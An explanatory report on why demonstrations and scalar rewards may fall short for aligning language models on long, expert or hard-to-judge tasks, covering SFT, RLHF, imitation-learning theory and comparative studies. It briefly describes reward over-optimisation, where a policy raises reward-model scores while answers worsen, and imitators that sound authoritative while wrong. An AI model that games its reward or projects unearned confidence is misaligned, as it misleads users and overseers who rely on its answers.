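# Limits of demonstrations and scalar rewards for aligning language models on complex tasks

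## How are language models trained from demonstrations and from rewards?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This report uses "alignment" in the narrow, practical sense of making a model behave as its users and developers intend. Post-training draws mainly on two sources of information: examples of good answers, which the model learns to copy, and scores for the model's own answers, which training aims to raise. Many researchers suspect that both sources become inadequate as tasks get longer and harder.

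### Copying demonstrations

A pretrained model continues text, even when that text is a question. An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of the pretrained GPT-3, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because exam papers are one of the places where such questions appear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a pretrained model with a post-trained one. Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about an internet gambling statute and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

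Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest repair. A person or a stronger model writes a demonstration, which is a prompt $x$ together with the desired output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts; $T$ is the length of the output in tokens; $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstration so far. (The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy". A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.) Pretraining uses the same formula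 on ordinary documents. Lambert explains that the main change in SFT is leaving the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

This loss falls when the model puts more probability on the exact token that the demonstrator wrote. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on whether the model's most likely alternative was a harmless synonym or a wrong digit that ruins the calculation. During training, the model also always predicts from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never from its own. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe the resulting limitation in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*: SFT can teach coherence, factual reliability or safety if the demonstrations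 contain enough of them, but it does not optimise any of these directly.

### Learning from comparisons

The second signal relies on people's ability to recognise good work, which they often have even when they could not produce the work themselves. CSET compares this to a spectator who can tell a good dancer from a bad one without being able to dance. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count this among the advantages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that is mostly critical of the method. RLHF turns these judgements into a numerical score and trains the model to raise it.

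It begins with comparisons. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a human labeller marks which is better. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which reads a prompt and a whole output and returns one number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

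$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in score into the range from 0 to 1: equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three points 95%. So the model assumes that every output has a single underlying strength and that labellers' choices are noisy readings of it. Fitting means choosing $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering

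$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the output that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences matter. Add 100 to every score and nothing changes, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

Once the reward model exists, the policy can write answers and collect scores without further human help. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

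$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ generated by the current policy. The first term in the brackets is the reward. The second is a penalty based on the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives the answer and the probability that $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, gives it. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 0.23. The penalty is needed because the reward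 model only approximates human judgement, and optimising the policy far enough against it raises the scores but makes the answers worse (over-optimisation).

In its simplest form, a policy-gradient update samples an answer $y$, scores it, and changes $\theta$ in proportion to $A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes the answer more likely, and $A$ is the answer's score minus the average score. The update makes the whole answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, but $A$ does not identify which tokens were responsible for the score. A verifiable reward keeps the same update but replaces $r_\phi$ with a program that runs unit tests on code, or compares a final answer with the known one, and uses the result as the reward. Developers have used this with great success in mathematics and programming,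 where such programs are easy to obtain.

### InstructGPT and its successors

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, made this sequence standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. For SFT they used 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations, 11,295 from labellers and 1,430 from customers. For the reward model they used 33,207 prompts. A labeller ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts overall. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. For the final models, the researchers also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage,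 which reduced the losses it caused on older language tests, though the models still trailed GPT-3 on a few of them, including translation.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT alone is a better measure of what rewards add to demonstrations. InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time, so the reward stage improved the outputs considerably, at least by labellers' preferences. It also took little computation next to pretraining. The main InstructGPT run took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

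Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for sixteen passes through the demonstrations. The models began to overfit after one pass, as measured by the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving human ratings. The loss had therefore stopped tracking quality, even though the tasks were easy, or at least short. The average demonstration was 38 tokens long for the labellers' own prompts and 88 for the customers', a few sentences at most, and every episode of reinforcement learning consisted of one prompt and one answer. Labellers could read the whole output before judging it, yet any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT is good evidence that demonstrations and rewards work on such tasks, but it doesn't show how well they work on a task that takes a professional a week.

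Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 still use both demonstrations and rewards, but they rely far more on reinforcement learning, much of it with verifiable rewards. Many also train several specialist models and then combine them into one. Developers differ in how much they rely on demonstrations. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a short SFT phase establishes response formats and tool-calling syntax, and reinforcement learning on long tasks is meant to build the abilities. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT covers the full range of reasoning and agent tasks. Demonstrations have also grown. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes SFT samples that include software engineering and other agentic work, packed into training sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

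The folding step usually uses on-policy distillation, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. The student model writes an output, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model then supplies target probabilities for every token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes this procedure. It gives the student much more detailed feedback than one score per answer, but it requires a teacher that has already been trained to do the task well.

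### What "complex" and "limit" mean

People who say that these methods break down on complex tasks may mean any of three kinds of complexity. A task can take more steps. Renaming a function across several hundred files is long, but a beginner can do it and a compiler will catch most mistakes. A task can also require more expertise. Writing a formal mathematical proof may take years of training, although a program can check it in seconds. Finally, the result can be harder to judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, one task that Ye and Benton (2026) give a model is to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on a research proposal in AI alignment. Many people could write such a plan in an afternoon, but it is hard to judge whether the experiment really is the best one to start with, and no program can do this. Ye and Benton call such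 tasks "fuzzy".

Large real projects tend to be complex in all three ways at once, which is perhaps why discussions so often conflate them, but each affects training differently. Fewer people can write demonstrations for a task that takes expertise to perform. If the output is hard to judge, trustworthy comparisons are scarcer, though demonstrations may be unaffected. Length affects both signals, because a model that has learned to continue an expert's work has to continue its own instead, and a single score has to cover many more decisions.

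A method meets an *efficiency limit* when supervision still improves the model but each further gain requires much more supervision than the last. It meets a *scalability limit* when more supervision of the same kind stops improving the model on harder tasks, however much is added. Ye and Benton provide an example of an efficiency limit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points out of 100, but it took on the order of 100,000 graded stories. At five minutes a story, a human expert would need more than 8,000 hours to grade them, which would be too expensive even though the scores were an effective training signal.

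More judges of the same ability do not remove a scalability limit. If none of the available judges can detect an error in a model's reports, hiring a thousand more like them yields a larger dataset with the same blind spot, which the reward model will learn. Ye and Benton make a related distinction between outputs that are too difficult for any human to supervise and outputs that a few experts could supervise if they had the time. Casper and colleagues also sort the problems of RLHF into "tractable" and "fundamental", but they call a problem fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They therefore classify the trade-off between the cost and the quality of human feedback as fundamental, although in the terms used here it is mainly a matter of efficiency.

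In practice, the two limits can be hard to tell apart. An experiment with a fixed budget may show a curve that flattens, which either limit could cause. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the amount of supervision and task difficulty separately, or from a mechanism that explains why more of the same supervision could not help.

The claim to test is that as tasks require more steps, more expertise to perform or more effort to judge, training on demonstrations and on scalar rewards runs first into efficiency limits and eventually into scalability limits. This combines twelve claims, one for each pairing of the two signals, three senses of complexity and two kinds of limit, and some could be true while others are false.

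## Why might copying demonstrations fail on long or hard tasks?

SFT trains a model to continue an expert's work, but in use the model has to continue its own work. The best-known argument that copying must fail on long tasks is based on this mismatch. It comes from imitation learning, the study of how robots and other software can learn from an expert's recorded behaviour, where SFT is called "behaviour cloning". Other objections, about the demonstrator's skill and the model's own knowledge, would apply even to a one-line answer.

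### How small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that a model will meet the same kind of inputs in use as in training. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a policy that imitates an expert violates this assumption, because its own actions determine what it sees next. If a learner in a racing game steers slightly wide, it ends up somewhere the expert never drove. No demonstration shows how to get back, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon $H$.

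Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the reasoning. Let the copy depart from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, let each step be worth one point, and suppose that after its first error the copy is lost and earns nothing more. It makes that first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and then loses the $H - t + 1$ points that remained. On average it loses

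$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} (H - t + 1) \;\le\; \min\{H,\; H^2 \varepsilon\}$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the copy gets through 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ rises from 10 points out of 100 to 1,000 out of 1,000, which is the most the copy could lose, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The sum itself rises less, from 4.9 points to 368, but the copy still loses about 75 times as many points on a task ten times as long. The copy would need an error rate of roughly 0.0001 per step to get through 1,000 steps as reliably as it gets through 100.

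Most of this depends on the assumption that the copy never recovers. If a model renames a function across several hundred files and misses one, the other files are unaffected, and the expected loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. An agent that runs its code and reads the error messages may even repair the mistake. Researchers in imitation learning have also tried to teach recovery directly. In an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert marks what it would have done in each state that the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. (On-policy distillation of language models is a close relative.)

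Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's own example perfectly after a single demonstration, so that example does not prove that every learner's loss must grow with the square of the task's length, $H$. They then construct harder cases in a tabular setting, where the learner treats each state (each situation it can be in) as unrelated to all the others. With $N$ demonstrations and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, they prove that for any learner there is a problem on which it loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ points. In a state that no demonstration visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions would lead, so it can only guess. Letting the learner question the expert as it acts does not improve this worst case. However, if the learner is told in advance where every action leads, and the expert always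 acts the same way in the same state, the loss falls to at most the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$.

This is hard to extend to language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible ten-token texts, and a tabular learner would have to guess on almost all of them. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, is useful because what it learns from one text carries over to similar ones.

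### Does the argument apply to language models?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the question for log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. If one adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a demonstration, the result is the log-probability of the whole demonstration. Training on this loss therefore fits the distribution of entire episodes, and standard statistical results limit how far the fitted distribution can be from the expert's after $n$ demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, one who always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

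$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward a policy earns, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\hat\pi$ is the copy. $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies training chooses among. The horizon does not appear in the formula. Suppose there are a million candidates, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

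The proof removes $H$ by counting errors per episode instead of per step. The copy and the expert pass through the same states until the copy first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the episode is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure lowers the episode's total reward by at most $R$. The earlier calculation assumed an error rate of 0.001 per step regardless of the demonstrations' length. But longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from, and under the theorem's assumptions the copy's errors must either become rarer per step or be concentrated in the same few episodes.

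Foster and colleagues tested how task length affects the gap between a model trained to copy an expert and the expert itself, using a simulated walking figure and an Atari game with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The gap stayed about the same at all lengths in the walking task and shrank somewhat with longer horizons in the game.

How much of this carries over to language models depends on the assumptions. One is that the set of candidate policies does not grow with the horizon. This is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every step, but learning a separate policy for each step would bring back a factor of $H$. Another is that the total reward stays bounded as the task gets longer. This holds if the task ends in a single pass or fail, but if every step earns its own point, then $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

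People do not write the same answer twice, so the deterministic expert is a poor model of a human demonstrator. For experts whose behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues show that the guaranteed bound on the gap between model and expert shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If each step is also rewarded separately, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with $H^2$, but many tasks do not combine varied expert behaviour with separate rewards for each step.

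The theorem is useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed changes with length, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of that number for a real model. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting as a candidate, the formula gives nearly 900 billion demonstrations to come within 10 points of the expert, which is far too pessimistic.

The most questionable assumption is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their own language experiment. They trained a small transformer to close nested brackets in the right order, then trained a new network of the same design on its output. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the copies did worse as the sequences got longer. They suggest that closing more brackets takes a more complicated policy, so the set of candidate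 policies has to grow. A rough measure of complexity, computed from the sizes of the expert network's weights, did rise with sequence length. This is only a correlation, but it fits the common experience that longer tasks are usually harder.

In a follow-up, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study experts whom the model cannot represent exactly. They measure the gap between model and expert by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Even if the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, next-token prediction can settle on one whose distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the sequence length in tokens. No other loss that sums over tokens removes the factor $H$ in the worst case. The demonstrations contain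 enough information to avoid this. But for a simplified class of language models, they prove that no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

Mismatches of this kind are probably common. Rohatgi and colleagues mention small models that learn from powerful teachers, and experts who act on information the learner cannot see. When a programmer fixes a bug after talking to a colleague, for example, the demonstration leaves out the decisive step. This gap remains even with unlimited demonstrations of the same kind. It therefore limits how much a given model can improve by copying, although a larger model or fuller demonstrations might raise that limit.

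Failures of copying in robots are limited evidence about language models. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, discuss earlier proofs that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when states and actions are continuous, such as positions and forces. In discrete settings such as language, the growth is polynomial or absent. They also prove that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from small disturbances, prevents the exponential growth. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be demonstrations that contain mistakes and their corrections, though the theorem does not cover that case.

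Some researchers, including Yann LeCun in 2023, have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation of predicting text one token at a time. Foster and colleagues instead expect that the observed failures come from difficulty fitting the expert's distribution, because of the network's design, the data or the optimisation. Theory since 2024 favours their view over the simple calculation that assumes a fixed error rate, but it is still consistent with many failures on tasks that get harder as they get longer.

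### The demonstrator's skill as a ceiling

All these guarantees compare the copy with the expert, and none of them requires the expert to be good at the task. The SFT loss is lowest, on average over new demonstrations, when the model reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of outputs, including mistakes. If an expert fails on 30% of tasks, a copy trained with unlimited data and a perfect fit will also fail on 30% of them. More demonstrations by the same expert bring the copy's failure rate closer to 30%, but never below it. If nobody can do the task, there are no successful demonstrations to copy.

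A model trained on demonstrations can sometimes outperform the individual demonstrators. Suppose that 70% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and the rest make different mistakes. A model that copies this mixture is right 70% of the time if it samples an answer, but it can be right nearly always if it gives its most probable answer. This requires that the mistakes differ and that the answers are short enough for the correct ones to match. Neither condition is likely to hold for a thousand-word research plan, because no two good plans are alike and most experts may share the same misconception.

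Developers can also discard failed demonstrations before training, so that the model learns only from an expert's successes. But a person or program then has to recognise the failures. The improvement over the demonstrator comes from this judgement about outcomes, which is the kind of information a reward supplies. Copying alone is therefore still limited by the demonstrator's ability, and how much that limit matters in practice depends on how easily people or programs can tell success from failure.

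### Style without competence

Demonstrations are cheap when a stronger model writes them. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested those claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset came mainly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

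In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from models trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitation models did no better than their base models, or did worse, on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects. More imitation data did little to raise the crowd workers' ratings, but larger base models brought steady gains.

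The imitators had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, the imitator trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explains the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms using ChatGPT's structure of an opening paragraph, a list and a closing summary, but its explanation is completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, which is why the researchers had left coding questions out of the human comparison.

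Gudibande and colleagues also tried a much narrower dataset. They prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modeled on the Natural Questions benchmark. The scores on that benchmark were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one, while training on the broad data widened it. This suggests that copying can transfer competence on a particular task if the demonstrations concentrate on that task. Format may explain part of the difference, though, because the benchmark counts only exact matches, and a model that has learned to write chatty paragraphs may know an answer without getting credit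 for it. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks, so the table does not establish that the broad imitators lost knowledge.

*LIMA* (2023), published the same month, took a similar view of fine-tuning but reached a more optimistic position. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with its users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning or modelling human preferences. They chose varied prompts from community question-and-answer forums and other sources, kept the responses in one consistent style, and set aside 300 further prompts for testing.

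Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly helps the model use them. On this view, copying demonstrations works well for bringing out a strong model's abilities but poorly for giving a weak model new ones. Their imitation models did pick up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text on a standard test. Demonstrations may be enough when the aim of alignment is to teach a manner of responding.

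Whether 1,000 examples are enough also depends on what one measures. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8k benchmark. The task-specific models performed far better on their tasks. Yet when GPT-4o judged the GSM8k responses using LIMA's judging prompt, the LIMA-style model won more often, despite giving many wrong answers. These preference judgements favoured presentation over correctness even in school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The experiment also counts against a strict reading of the hypothesis, since a modest number of demonstrations clearly improved more than style. A defender could reply that the model already had the mathematical ability and the examples only drew it out, and the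 hypothesis is too loosely worded to settle that dispute.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as measurements of what models can do. The imitators of 2023 started from small base models and learned from conversational answers, which often give the conclusion with little of the work behind it. Training recipes in 2026 use demonstrations that include long stretches of reasoning and software engineering, so a model can copy the method as well as the result. The 2023 findings remain good evidence for the narrower claim that an imitator can match its teacher's style long before it matches the teacher's accuracy, and that a hurried judge may not notice the difference.

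### Demonstrations of things the model does not know

Gudibande and colleagues also raise the possibility that a better demonstrator could make a model less truthful, an idea they credit to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg. For example, a demonstration might answer an obscure question with an exact date. If the model already knows the date, training strengthens its habit of reporting what it knows. If it doesn't, it can reduce the loss either by memorising that date or by becoming more likely to give a confident date whenever a question seems to call for one. What the model learns from the same demonstration therefore depends on what it already knew. For this reason, Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may sometimes want to avoid imitating better models.

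Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about things it had known before, and this increase was roughly linear in the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned. Most of the harm came late in training, so stopping early limited it.

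The harm therefore depends on how far the demonstrator's knowledge and judgement exceed the model's. An expert working on a difficult problem relies on facts and unwritten judgements that a weaker model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues tested isolated facts, and it remains uncertain whether unexplained decisions in a proof or a research plan have the same effect. If they do, adding demonstrations from increasingly skilled experts could teach a model to imitate leaps of reasoning that it cannot make soundly, unless the demonstrations also spell out the intermediate steps.

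## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning on demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning might avoid some weaknesses of copying demonstrations, because the model practises on its own outputs and learns which of them succeed. Researchers have tested this by training the same model both ways and comparing the results on tasks that differ from the training tasks. With the usual training methods, reinforcement learning generally does better, but much of the gap disappears when researchers change the demonstrations or the loss.

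### A card game with changed rules

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which uses two tasks whose rules can change while the underlying skill stays the same. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time, when the prompt states the new rule. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets. Its commands are compass directions ("northeast") in training and relative directions ("slightly left") at test time. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

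Chu and colleagues started every run from the same checkpoint, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, and continued with either SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The scores below, measured under the changed rules, are the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of single steps that were correct in navigation.

| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
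|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The pattern was the same when the task's appearance changed instead of its rules. When the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised its score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Under the training rules, SFT generally performed about as well as reinforcement learning, except in the card game with images, where it stayed below about 30% in ten further runs with different settings.

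Most of the gap in the table comes from SFT making the model worse. In text navigation, reinforcement learning gained 11 points and SFT lost 79.5. The gains also look smaller over a whole task. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete about 43% of ten-step routes, and one with 45% would complete almost none. In the image version with changed rules, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes.

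SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but their data differed. SFT used single expert answers. In reinforcement learning, a program checked each attempt and let the model try again, up to five times in the card game. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten. When Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and the checker's messages to the SFT data, performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from the data, but later experiments have made this conclusion doubtful.

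Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT in these experiments. Without SFT, the base model's responses were so long and unfocused that the checker could not extract an answer, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning could not fix a checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted, either.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

SFT can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each relative to the rest of the group. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance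 on unrelated benchmarks. The SFT models lost more of it as they improved on the new task, most severely when that task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by correct method A 30% of the time and by correct method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, the trained model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If the model instead learns to copy demonstrations that always use B, the divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, although both trained models are always correct.

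Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding wrong answers in this way gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest divergence from the start. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. Real neural networks don't satisfy these conditions exactly, but the experiments fit the prediction. In a toy task with images of digits, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. For the language models it accounted for 71%. (These figures average over the starting model's outputs. Averaging over the trained model's outputs, as in the example above, gave 93% in the toy task.)

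SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning when its demonstrations are far from what the model would have written itself. The strongest evidence for this comes from changing the demonstrations. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

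The main comparison used the same starting model and prompts for both methods, but different data and amounts of computation. The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and included one correct solution per problem, while GRPO sampled 64 answers per prompt. Some of the forgetting may therefore be due to the difference between R1's writing style and the small model's.

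### Is checking an answer simpler than producing it?

Staying close to the starting model may be only part of the explanation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training against a reward model, as in RLHF, should work better than training the policy directly on human comparisons. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgements.

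Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does train on them directly, by treating the policy as its own reward model. In the simplest version, the reward of an answer is its log-probability, $r_\pi(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, and training fits these rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. In RLHF, the policy instead maximises a separately fitted reward $r$, here with a bonus for varied outputs in place of the KL penalty. If any policy is allowed, the solution is

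$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x, y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x, y'))}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y'$. If $r$ is the log-probability under some policy, the formula simply returns that policy. So if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, and both methods find their exact optimum, the separate reward model adds nothing.

In practice, using a reward model does improve results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries with and without one, using the same starting model, human comparisons, optimiser and number of updates. With the reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the pair that the reward model scored best and worst. This raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 points over training directly on the human comparisons. The methods differed in the computation spent on writing and ranking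 summaries, but extra training did not explain the improvement. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts also hardly helped.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for recognising good answers is often simpler than a rule for producing them. For a maze, a few examples may be enough to teach a reward model that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction. The simpler reward can be learned from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well on it. This fits the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at picking the best summaries.

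If their hypothesis is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks that are as hard to check as to do. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging it, and the advantage shrank to at most about one point. It vanished when they judged full summaries by ROUGE-L, a score for how many words appear in the same order in a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model would have to know the reference summary for each prompt, and a policy that knew it could write it out. These results support the hypothesis, but they come from a single kind of task, and two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve.

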